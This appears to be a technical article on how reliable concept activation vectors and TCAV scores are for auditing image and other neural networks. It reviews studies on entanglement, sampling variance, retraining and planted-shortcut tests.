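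Nicolson and colleagues trained small six-layer convolutional networks until accuracy on the training data exceeded 99.99%. Accuracy on new images from the standard version was 99.98%. They argue that a network this accurate must use the concepts correctly. If colours, shapes and textures combine freely, an object's colour doesn't indicate whether it is a striped triangle, so a network that relied heavily on colour would make mistakes.

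This argument rules out large effects better than small ones, because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. A network could add 0.1 to its "striped triangles" score whenever an object is red and still classify every image correctly, as long as its scores are normally much more than 0.1 from the threshold. TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative, so even this small effect could give red a TCAV score of 1. The answer key is therefore reliable for the concepts that decide the class but only approximate for the others.

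### Linking red to triangles

To study entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the simpler dataset:

- **Unlinked:** every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- **Partly linked:** only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- **Fully linked:** all red objects are triangles, and all triangles are red.

They then compared the CAVs for different concepts by their cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors of length one. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

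The vectors for red and triangle had no positive similarity in the unlinked dataset and a small positive similarity in the partly linked dataset. In the fully linked dataset, they were almost as similar to each other as two red vectors trained with different random negatives. The dot products in the formal definition of entanglement changed in the same way. Triangle images lay about as far along the red vector as random images in the unlinked dataset, but further along it in the two linked datasets.

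The experiment shows that the vectors are entangled, but it doesn't separate the effect of any mixing of the two concepts by the networks from the effect of the probe images, which changed along with the training images. Each positive example for red contains four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. In the partly linked dataset, red objects can only be triangles, so every positive example would show four red triangles. A classifier trained on those images could pick up triangles even if the network stored colour and shape completely separately, just as the ruler vector picked up plasters.

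Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and green, often had negative similarities. These similarities were weaker in the standard dataset, which Nicolson and colleagues suggest is because it has more colours. The simplified layer with one activation per colour supports their explanation. With three equally common colours, the red vector is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and the green one is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), so their cosine similarity is −0.5. With six equally common colours, it is −0.2.

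Nicolson and colleagues next computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". Only the stripes and triangle concepts should raise the classifier's output for this class, and in the unlinked dataset only those two had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the partly linked dataset, red also had a high TCAV score. The red and triangle vectors were only slightly similar, but the classifier's tilt towards plasters was also small and still produced a TCAV score of 1.

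### Whether the network uses red

Nicolson and colleagues call the high score for red misleading. They conclude that the network is unlikely to use red because it correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles among the 5,000 test images in the partly linked dataset.

The count does show that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle, because it also recognised the green and blue ones. With no errors in 2,374 images, the true rate of missed striped triangles is probably below about 0.13%. The count includes only images that contain a striped triangle, so it doesn't measure false alarms in the other 2,626.

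A network can use red as partial evidence without making a mistake on these images. Suppose it gives each object 2 points for stripes, 1 for being a triangle and 0.7 for being red, then subtracts 2.5. It reports a striped triangle if any object's total is above zero.

| Object | Occurs in the partly linked dataset | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red striped triangle | Yes | 1.2 | Correct |
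| Green striped triangle | Yes | 0.5 | Correct |
| Red spotted triangle | Yes | −0.8 | Correct |
| Green striped square | Yes | −0.5 | Correct |
| Red striped square | No | 0.2 | Wrong |

This network would classify every image in the dataset correctly. It would fail only on a red striped square, which appears in neither the training nor the test images. For this network, a high TCAV score for red would be correct.

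There are reasons to take this possibility seriously. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found, using synthetic data, that deep networks can prefer an "available" feature, meaning one that is easy to extract, over one that predicts the label better. Colour is available in Elements, since linear classifiers recognise it well in every layer, while shape and texture are harder to recognise in an early layer. However, to find green and blue triangles, the network has to detect triangles without help from colour, so red has little to add.

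A direct test would be to take images with a green striped triangle, repaint the triangle red and measure how much the "striped triangles" score changes. In the network from the table, the score would rise by 0.7. Both versions of the image occur in the partly linked dataset, so neither would be unfamiliar to the network. Counting errors can't replace this test, because the answer would be "striped triangle" before and after. Without the test, an auditor could not tell whether the high score for red was a false positive caused by the tilted vector or a true sign that the network uses red.

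### Vectors for the left and the right

Nicolson and colleagues used spatial norms to check which parts of an image a CAV covers. If the CAV has the entries $v_{a,b,1}, \ldots, v_{a,b,D}$ for the position in row $a$ and column $b$ of the grid, the spatial norm there is

$$s_{a,b} = \sqrt{v_{a,b,1}^2 + v_{a,b,2}^2 + \cdots + v_{a,b,D}^2}.$$

With only two values per position, entries of 0.3 and −0.4 would give a norm of 0.5.

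In Elements, the researchers can restrict red objects to the left or right side of the probe images. Vectors trained on left-side images had large norms on the left and norms near zero elsewhere, and vectors trained on right-side images showed the reverse. When the objects could appear anywhere, the average norms were roughly uniform across the image.

That average hides variation between individual vectors. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each vector for "striped" had norms that were uneven across the image, in a pattern that changed with the set of random negatives. The norms evened out only when Nicolson and colleagues averaged them over many vectors. An auditor who trains a single CAV may therefore get one that gives little weight to part of the image, even if the positive examples have no such bias.

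A vector can depend on location even if the network's answer doesn't, so Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left", where the correct answer depends on position. For this class, TCAV scores were high both for the general vectors for stripes and triangles and for the vectors trained on left-hand examples. The scores for vectors trained on right-hand examples often didn't differ significantly from the random baseline.

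This is stronger evidence than the result for red, because the network could not have learned these classes without using position. An auditor using only the general vectors would have learned that stripes matter, but would have needed the left- and right-hand vectors to see that their location matters too.

Convolutional networks can respond differently to the same object depending on where it appears, although people often assume otherwise because these networks apply the same filters at every position. Nicolson explains in his thesis that padding, which adds artificial values around the edge of the grid, treats the edges differently from the middle, and that pooling within small neighbourhoods can make the result depend on exactly where an object falls.

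Researchers can't move the objects in ImageNet photographs, so Nicolson and colleagues greyed out either the middle or the edges of images to make vectors for "striped edges" and "striped middle". They tested a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. For classes such as "anemone fish", at least one concept had a TCAV score above the random baseline at one location and below it at the other. This suggests that the network's response to a concept depends on where the concept appears. But nobody knows how the network should respond, since a reef around the edge of a photograph and a texture in the middle may be different kinds of evidence for a fish.

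The appendix reports a preliminary test of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on the version of Elements with location-dependent classes. Its TCAV scores for the left- and right-hand vectors differed, but much less than those of a ResNet-50. The researchers could not use spatial norms to see which areas the transformer's vectors covered. The result shows that location can matter in such networks, but one model and one artificial dataset are not enough to tell how often it does.

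### How often layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues also measured the mismatch between a concept's vectors in an earlier and a later layer. For stripes in the ResNet-50, the mismatch was smaller than with random vectors, so the two concept vectors have something in common. But it was larger than with a later-layer vector that they had adjusted to minimize the mismatch.

This mismatch matters to an auditor mainly if it changes the conclusion. In one Elements network, the TCAV score for "cross" in the fourth layer suggested that crosses raise the score for the class "solid red squares", while the one in the fifth layer suggested that they lower it. Poor decodability doesn't explain the conflict, because the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. A cross is never evidence for a solid red square, so the positive result is probably the misleading one. An auditor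 of a real model wouldn't have a known answer to help decide between the two scores.

To find out how common these conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a *layer consistency score* for each pair of concept and class. If $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number in which the TCAV score exceeds the random baseline, the score is

$$\left|2\left(\frac{n}{L} - 0.5\right)\right|.$$

The score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a seven-to-one split gives 0.75 and a six-to-two split gives 0.5. A score of 0.5 or less therefore means that at least a quarter of the layers are on the opposite side from the majority.

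| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of scores at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share of scores equal to 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The means are well above the average of about 0.27 that would result if each of eight layers fell on either side of the baseline at random. But low scores are common enough to matter in an audit. If these rates carried over, an auditor who tested 20 concepts for one class could expect about three to five to score 0.5 or less. The ImageNet figures come from only 16 concepts and six classes, three of which are zebra, tiger and leopard, so they may not be typical.

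The consistency score depends only on which side of the baseline each result falls on, so a TCAV score of 0.55 counts the same as one of 0.95. It also doesn't measure whether the result is correct, because the same tilt in every layer could produce a perfect score of 1.

For the same reason, an auditor should be cautious about methods that make the layers agree. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the vectors from several layers into one, then translates it back into a vector for each layer. It trains the combination to reduce the variation in TCAV scores between layers, so any agreement afterwards is partly a result of the training. A second training objective keeps the new vectors close to the originals, but this also preserves any tilt the originals shared. If two layers represent different versions of a concept, making their scores agree could hide a difference the auditor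 should know about.

### Using the properties instead of abandoning CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues argue that CAVs are still usable despite these results, because auditors can check for all three properties and sometimes take advantage of them. They recommend training CAVs in several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts and looking at the spatial norms. Their best example of taking advantage of a property is the use of separate left- and right-hand vectors, which revealed something about the network that the general vector did not.

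Some problems are easier to check for than others. Spatial norms need no extra labels, and testing more layers mostly takes computing time. However, comparing vectors can reveal entanglement only with concepts the auditor has thought of. Someone who tested colours in the partly linked dataset but never trained a vector for triangles would miss the entanglement between red and triangles.

An auditor who finds a problem also has to decide what to conclude from it. The thesis acknowledges that it is still unclear which layer to use, or how to combine results from several layers into a statement about the whole model. When Nicolson and colleagues applied their own recommendations to a melanoma classifier, different layers gave conflicting results for the ruler concept, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion.

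### What changes with real photographs

In Elements, "red" and "triangle" have exact definitions, and the researchers know every property of every object. Real concepts are rarely so separate. Nicolson and colleagues point out that people expect the sky to be blue, so a "sky" vector that responds to blue isn't necessarily wrong. In their ImageNet vectors, "field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", while "sidewalk" was most similar to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge photographs were taken beside a path or road. Some of these similarities may come from the concepts themselves and others from the choice of photographs, and we can't tell which from the similarity scores alone.

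The argument from accuracy is also weaker for real classifiers. It depends on a network that makes almost no mistakes on images in which the concepts combine freely. Real classifiers make more mistakes, and their training images contain many correlations that nobody has listed. Experiments on Elements can show that a link between two concepts can mislead TCAV, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of the link.

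An experiment with real photographs suggests that the problem is common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary concept classifiers on activations from a ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each of 148 kinds of object. For each object, they then trained a second classifier whose positive examples were photographs that the first had wrongly labelled as containing the object. The second "horse" classifier, for example, never saw a horse during training.

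The second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy on the original concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept.

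The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates the problem, because the first classifier selected the examples that trained the second. Some of the shared features may also belong to the concept. A cow that the classifier labels as a horse has four legs and a coat of hair, and it is reasonable for a "horse" vector to respond to these, unlike a fence or a meadow. The accuracy of 74% is harder to dismiss, because it means that a classifier trained without images of the object can come within seven percentage points of one trained with them. An accuracy of around 80% is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents the concept in its label.

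## Repeating the analysis with new samples, datasets and trained models

An auditor who doubts a CAV might compute the TCAV score again and see whether it changes. The second analysis could use new random examples, a different probe dataset or a newly trained copy of the network.

### New random examples

*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) was an early report that CAVs depend on the random examples. The CAVs varied widely in how many of a concept's images they could identify, depending on the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

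Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random examples $N$ grows. They keep the positive examples fixed. The result is easiest to see for the difference of means, because the average of $N$ independent examples has $1/N$ of the variance of a single example. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for penalised logistic regression:

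$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $v_N$ is the vector from $N$ random examples and $v_\infty$ is the vector it approaches as $N$ grows. The errors, multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, settle into a normal distribution with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, so ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth. The proof assumes that the limit $v_\infty$ exists and shows how fast the vector gets there.

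They then measured the variance for 10 to 300 random examples, using models for images, text, tables and combinations of images and text. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$. For three texture concepts in one layer of a ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these values:

| Method for the CAV | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
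| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

An exact $1/N$ rule would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, hardly improves. One reason may be that its training procedure is itself random. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point to a related problem. Their classifiers separated the training photographs perfectly for every concept, so many different boundaries fit equally well, and the training software determines which one the auditor gets.

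Adding more random negative examples also can't make up for having few positive ones. According to Schnoor and colleagues, if the positive examples are a random sample too, the covariance of the difference of means is $\Sigma_1/n_1 + \Sigma_2/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of negative and positive examples, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of the two groups. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples. If both groups are equally varied, going from 50 negative examples to 5,000 only roughly halves the variance, because the contribution from the 50 positives stays the same.

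### Why a stable vector can have an unstable score

A more stable vector doesn't always give a more stable TCAV score, because the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the derivative for one zebra photograph would be 0.1 with unlimited random examples, and that with $N$ examples the estimate varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a second photograph, the true derivative is exactly zero. The probability that each photograph counts as positive is then:

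| Random examples | True derivative 0.1 | True derivative 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 50% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |
| 2,500 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The estimate for the second photograph gets closer and closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip.

These sign flips don't average out over a class, because all the photographs share one CAV. Suppose there are 200 zebra photographs, and 160 of them have clearly positive derivatives. The other 40 have identical gradients and a true derivative of zero. The estimated derivatives for those 40 all change sign together, so the TCAV score is 0.8 in half the runs and 1.0 in the other half, however many random examples the auditor uses.

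Wenkmann and Garreau prove the $1/N$ rule for the vector, but they support their claim about the score with this kind of argument and with measurements. A true derivative is rarely exactly zero, so most scores would probably settle eventually, but this could take a very large number of random examples. In the example above, it would take 40,000 to get the sign of a derivative of 0.01 right 98% of the time.

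The scores varied much more in some tests than in others. In the ResNet-50 layer, with logistic regression, the fitted standard deviation of the score fell from 0.07 with 10 random examples to 0.04 with 300. For concepts made of positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT language model, it fell from 0.24 to 0.15 at the later of two layers. The scores varied most for the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income. With a support vector machine, one layer's score still had a standard deviation of 0.32 at 300 examples, so a first run could easily give 0.8 and a second 0.3.

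### Averaging scores or smoothing them

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples into $s$ groups, training a CAV on each and averaging the $s$ scores. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. In an experiment with 2,000 random images, the average score became more stable as they divided the images into more groups. For uses that need a stable vector, such as steering a model, they instead recommend computing a single difference of means from all the random examples.

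Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the sample makes each vector noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. With a budget of 400 random examples, a single CAV trained on all of them gives the photograph with a true derivative of 0.1 a positive derivative 98% of the time. Each of sixteen CAVs trained on 25 examples does so only 69% of the time. Splitting reduces the standard deviation of this photograph's contribution from 0.15 to 0.12, but it also moves the average from 0.98 to 0.69, further from the correct value of 1.

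Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses the whole sample for one vector and replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. If $S_i$ is the derivative for photograph $i$ and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of its sampling error, the score for a class of $m$ photographs is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, a derivative of zero counts as 0.5, a derivative one standard deviation above zero as 0.84, and one two standard deviations above as 0.98. For the difference of means, the auditor can estimate $\tau_i$ without training more vectors. They take the dot product of the photograph's gradient with the activations of each probe example, compute the variance of these products among the positives and among the negatives, divide each variance by the number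 of examples in its group, and add the two results to get $\tau_i^2$.

The constant $\kappa$ controls how sharply the count changes around zero. At $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior expectation about its sign. At $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score is the same as when the sample is split into $s$ groups. The variance is never larger than with splitting, and it is about a third lower for a concept with no influence.

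Smoothing reduces the coin-flip problem but doesn't remove it. If the true derivative is zero, $S_i/\tau_i$ has the same distribution at every sample size, because the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate as the sample grows. At $\kappa = 1$ the photograph's contribution is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, or about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for ordinary TCAV and 0.05 for an average over five groups. The smooth score also mixes a concept's influence with the auditor's uncertainty, so a value near 0.5 can mean either a neutral concept or too few examples.

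Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten bird classes and three trained networks. They redrew the probe examples 250 times for each setting, using samples of 40, 160 and 400. Class scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with α-TCAV using the $\kappa$ that matches five groups. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing helps little when an auditor only wants to know which concepts score highest. It is more useful for deciding whether a borderline concept has any influence.

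### New probe datasets

Drawing new random examples leaves the concept's own photographs unchanged. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead replaced the whole probe dataset in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene.

One concept-based method predicts the network's answer from the objects in each photograph. With ADE20k, the most important objects for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. A second method labels individual neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets, including one that was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

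Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained CAVs for 32 concepts that appear in both ADE20k and Pascal. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. They suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

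The low similarity could come from random error rather than from differences in how the datasets define the concepts. Two vectors with the same true direction would have a similarity of 0.08 if each contained an independent random error 3.4 times as long as the true part. Comparing vectors from two halves of the same dataset would show how much of the difference is random. The disagreement about hockey arenas is more worrying for an auditor, because the explanations themselves changed.

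Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the training data. This avoids judging a network on unfamiliar images, but it causes a problem when looking for shortcuts. If rulers and plasters appear together in the training data, they will probably appear together in a similar probe dataset, and the ruler vector will point partly towards plasters.

### Difficult concepts and long explanations

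In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues question whether networks can use some of the concepts in these explanations. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, toilets should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on a ResNet-18's activations and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

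Some researchers argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This requirement seems too strict, because several weak clues can together provide strong evidence. A network with unreliable evidence for a toilet, a shower and a bathtub could still identify a bathroom with fairly high confidence. But an auditor has little reason to trust the concept activation vector (CAV) for a concept that a classifier can barely detect.

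People also struggle with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and gave each ten photographs. Some participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present and then guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. Others saw only example images from each class.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
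| Concepts present that participants found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy in predicting the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Accuracy varied so much between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, that the advantage over example images may be due to chance. The researchers recommend a limit of 32 concepts, based mostly on a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Performance didn't suddenly drop at 32. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and someone debugging a medical model might accept a longer list.

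*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a model whose list of concepts comes from the language model GPT-3. Generating the list again barely changed the model's accuracy, from an average of 71.95% to 71.89%, but the explanations of individual images used different concepts and weights.

Probes that are stable on one dataset can be much less stable when applied to another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Across three seeds, the AUC had a standard deviation below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. When the probes were applied to a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for two models. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) warns that if the same language model wrote a probe's training and test examples from the same prompt, high test accuracy may not carry over to other text.

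### Retraining the network

Training a network twice on the same data usually produces different weights, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested whether TCAV results stay consistent across such retrained networks. They trained five copies of a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation, a disorder that makes the heartbeat irregular, in 10-second segments of heart recordings. The data came from 84 recordings, each about a day long. The original network reached an AUC of 0.976 on new patients.

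They tested three concepts at three depths in the network: irregular timing between heartbeats, abnormal beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. All three are related to atrial fibrillation, so a CAV might simply separate recordings with the disorder from those without it. To prevent this, they built the CAVs only from recordings without atrial fibrillation. In the original network, this reversed one of the nine results, made one significant and made another nonsignificant. They then repeated the controlled analysis on the other four copies. The table shows how many of the five networks had a significant positive (+) or negative (−) association, or none (0).

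| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5+ | 2+, 2−, 1 none | 3+, 2 none |
| Abnormal beats | 5+ | 3+, 2− | 4+, 1 none |
| Distance from a rhythm change | 2+, 3− | 4−, 1 none | 2+, 2−, 1 none |

Jennah and colleagues report that three of the nine results replicated, four reversed and two were inconclusive. They count a result as replicated only if it is significant and in the same direction in all five networks. But one of the three, distance from a rhythm change in the middle layer, was not significant in the original network, so by their rule only two replicated and three were inconclusive.

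The rule for reversals is much more lenient because it requires only one copy with a significant result in the opposite direction. If each network's direction were a coin toss, 15 out of 16 results would count as reversals. All four reversals would remain if the rule required two disagreeing copies, and two would remain if it required three. The early-layer results for irregular timing and abnormal beats are encouraging because all five networks would agree by chance only 1 time in 16.

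Statistical significance is also easy to reach in this study. Each comparison uses 200 CAVs for the concept and 200 random ones, so a difference in mean score of a fifth of the standard deviation across CAVs would pass a 5% threshold. Some of the reversals could therefore be between small effects. The final-layer results may have another problem. After that layer, the network only averages the activations and passes them to a classification stage. If this stage is linear, each CAV in the final layer must score exactly 0 or 1, as in the layers that Nicolson and colleagues excluded.

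### Different explanations for different networks

A result that reverses after retraining can still be correct. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarises research on the *Rashomon effect*, where many different models can perform equally well on the same data. Even a perfect explanation describes only one of these models, and models with almost the same accuracy can respond to a feature in opposite ways. One copy of the heart network might rely on irregular timing, while another relies on the small wave that precedes a normal heartbeat and disappears in atrial fibrillation. The two copies would then have different scores for irregular timing, and both scores would be correct.

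The score can reverse between networks even when they behave identically, because Jennah and colleagues used logistic regression weights as their CAVs, and these weights change when the activations are rescaled. To distinguish a real difference between the networks from an error in the score, an auditor could change the gaps between heartbeats in the same recordings and compare how the five networks respond.

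Other studies of retraining compare what networks have learned but don't test whether TCAV scores reverse. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares image networks after further training on bird photographs. Changing the seed for this training changed the concepts the networks learned, but the two networks were still more similar (about 0.89) than networks that started from different kinds of initial training (about 0.80). This is evidence of real differences between retrained networks, but it comes from one pair of seeds, and both networks started from the same weights.

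*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports more encouraging signs that independently trained networks learn concepts in similar ways, based on one architecture and two concepts. However, agreement between seeds may understate how much equally good models can differ, because random variation in training often produces similar internal representations, according to *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that some sparse autoencoder features do not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed, even though they receive plausible descriptions.

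Auditors can't repeat the analysis on retrained copies of most large language models, because no such copies are available. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, for this kind of research. Retrained copies are also unnecessary for some audits. A hospital that uses one network needs an explanation of that network, even if retrained copies would behave differently. It needs a new audit when the developer replaces the network with a retrained version.

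### Results that are stable but wrong

Repeating an analysis can only expose errors that change between repetitions. In the bird experiment, the attributes were more common in some species than in others, so a vector for an attribute could partly represent species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second, balanced reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. As the sample grew from 40 to 400, the class scores became more stable, but for some of the smoothed methods, the scores' error relative to the balanced reference rose slightly. With less random error, the difference between the unbalanced and balanced directions became easier to see.

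Repeating the analysis on a new dataset can fail in the same way. In the earlier skin-cancer example, 90% of the photographs with rulers contained plasters, compared with 10% of those without, and the ruler vector was (1, 0.8). Suppose the figures at a second clinic are 70% and 30%, which gives a ruler vector of (1, 0.4). For a model that relies only on plasters, both vectors give a TCAV score of 1 for "ruler", so the second result seems to confirm the first. To avoid this, the auditor would need photographs in which plasters are equally common with and without rulers. The vector would then be close to (1, 0), and its score would be as likely to be 0 as 1.

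## Tests with shortcuts planted in the training data

Repeating an analysis cannot reveal an error that occurs every time, so researchers also test explanations on models whose shortcuts they already know. They plant a mark in the training images of one class, train one model on the marked images and another on the originals, and compute the same explanations for both. A reliable method should identify the mark only for the model that learned it. The rest of each image is usually a real X-ray or photograph, unlike in Elements. In a similar design for language models, researchers plant hidden behaviours.

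### Checking that the model learned the shortcut

Adding a mark doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore measured each model's reliance before trying to explain it. In one of their tasks, a network sorts X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of children before puberty. After training, they took untagged X-rays that the model assigned to other stages, added the tag, and counted how many answers changed to "pre-puberty":

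$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \,\big|\, f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big).$$

A model counted as relying on the tag if its score was above 0.85, meaning the tag changed more than 85 of every 100 answers. A model counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a similar check for sound recordings. The researchers compare a model's performance on test sets with and without the planted sound. If the model has not learned the shortcut, they judge its explanation by the standard for a clean model, because an explanation that correctly shows no shortcut could otherwise count as a miss.

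### Shortcuts the auditor suspects and shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals: the tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To test TCAV on the hand X-rays, they used six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, as the ordinary concepts. A radiologist marked these regions in 325 images, and they trained the classifier for each concept 100 times.

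An auditor who suspects a shortcut can add it to the list of concepts. When the shortcuts were on the list, the TCAV scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. The scores also gave no false alarms for the normal models.

Heatmaps were more prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. The four heatmap methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, and still averaged 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't.

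To imitate an auditor who didn't suspect a shortcut, the researchers compared only the scores for the ordinary concepts, and found no significant difference between the normal models and the models with shortcuts. An auditor would have had no clear warning, although a test on six concepts can easily miss a small difference. The researchers also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

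A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
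|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who saw TCAV scores and had been warned about possible shortcuts tended to reject the shortcut model. Among those who hadn't been warned, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. With TCAV, the warning also lowered the rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so part of the effect may be general suspicion.

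### Traces of an unsuspected shortcut

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these comparisons used a different scale for each type of explanation. They replaced the human auditor with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model has a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, used 140 of these to train the classifier and tested it on the other 60, where random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

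On two datasets of simple shapes, the classifier was 72–100% accurate with heatmaps, 68–89% with influential training images and 57–74% with concepts. The concept method extracts concept labels from a network's activations and is not TCAV. Accuracy was above 50% even for images that came from unaffected classes and did not contain the planted signal, where people would see nothing unusual in the explanation.

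This shows that explanations contain traces of a shortcut, but not that an auditor could find them. The classifier had learned from 140 models, each labeled by whether it had the shortcut to be detected, and half of them did. An auditor with one model and no list of suspected shortcuts has no such labeled examples.

A shortcut might also be detectable indirectly, because a model that relies on it relies less on the real concepts. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each rate. They measured reliance on the block by comparing accuracy with and without it, and checked whether the average importance of real concepts fell as reliance grew. With TCAV, it did not fall reliably. The correlation with the expected pattern was 0.27 on photographs of faces and −0.42 on photographs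 of everyday scenes, and neither was significant. The paper's own method, which hides the concept in the image and measures the change in the model's output, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82.

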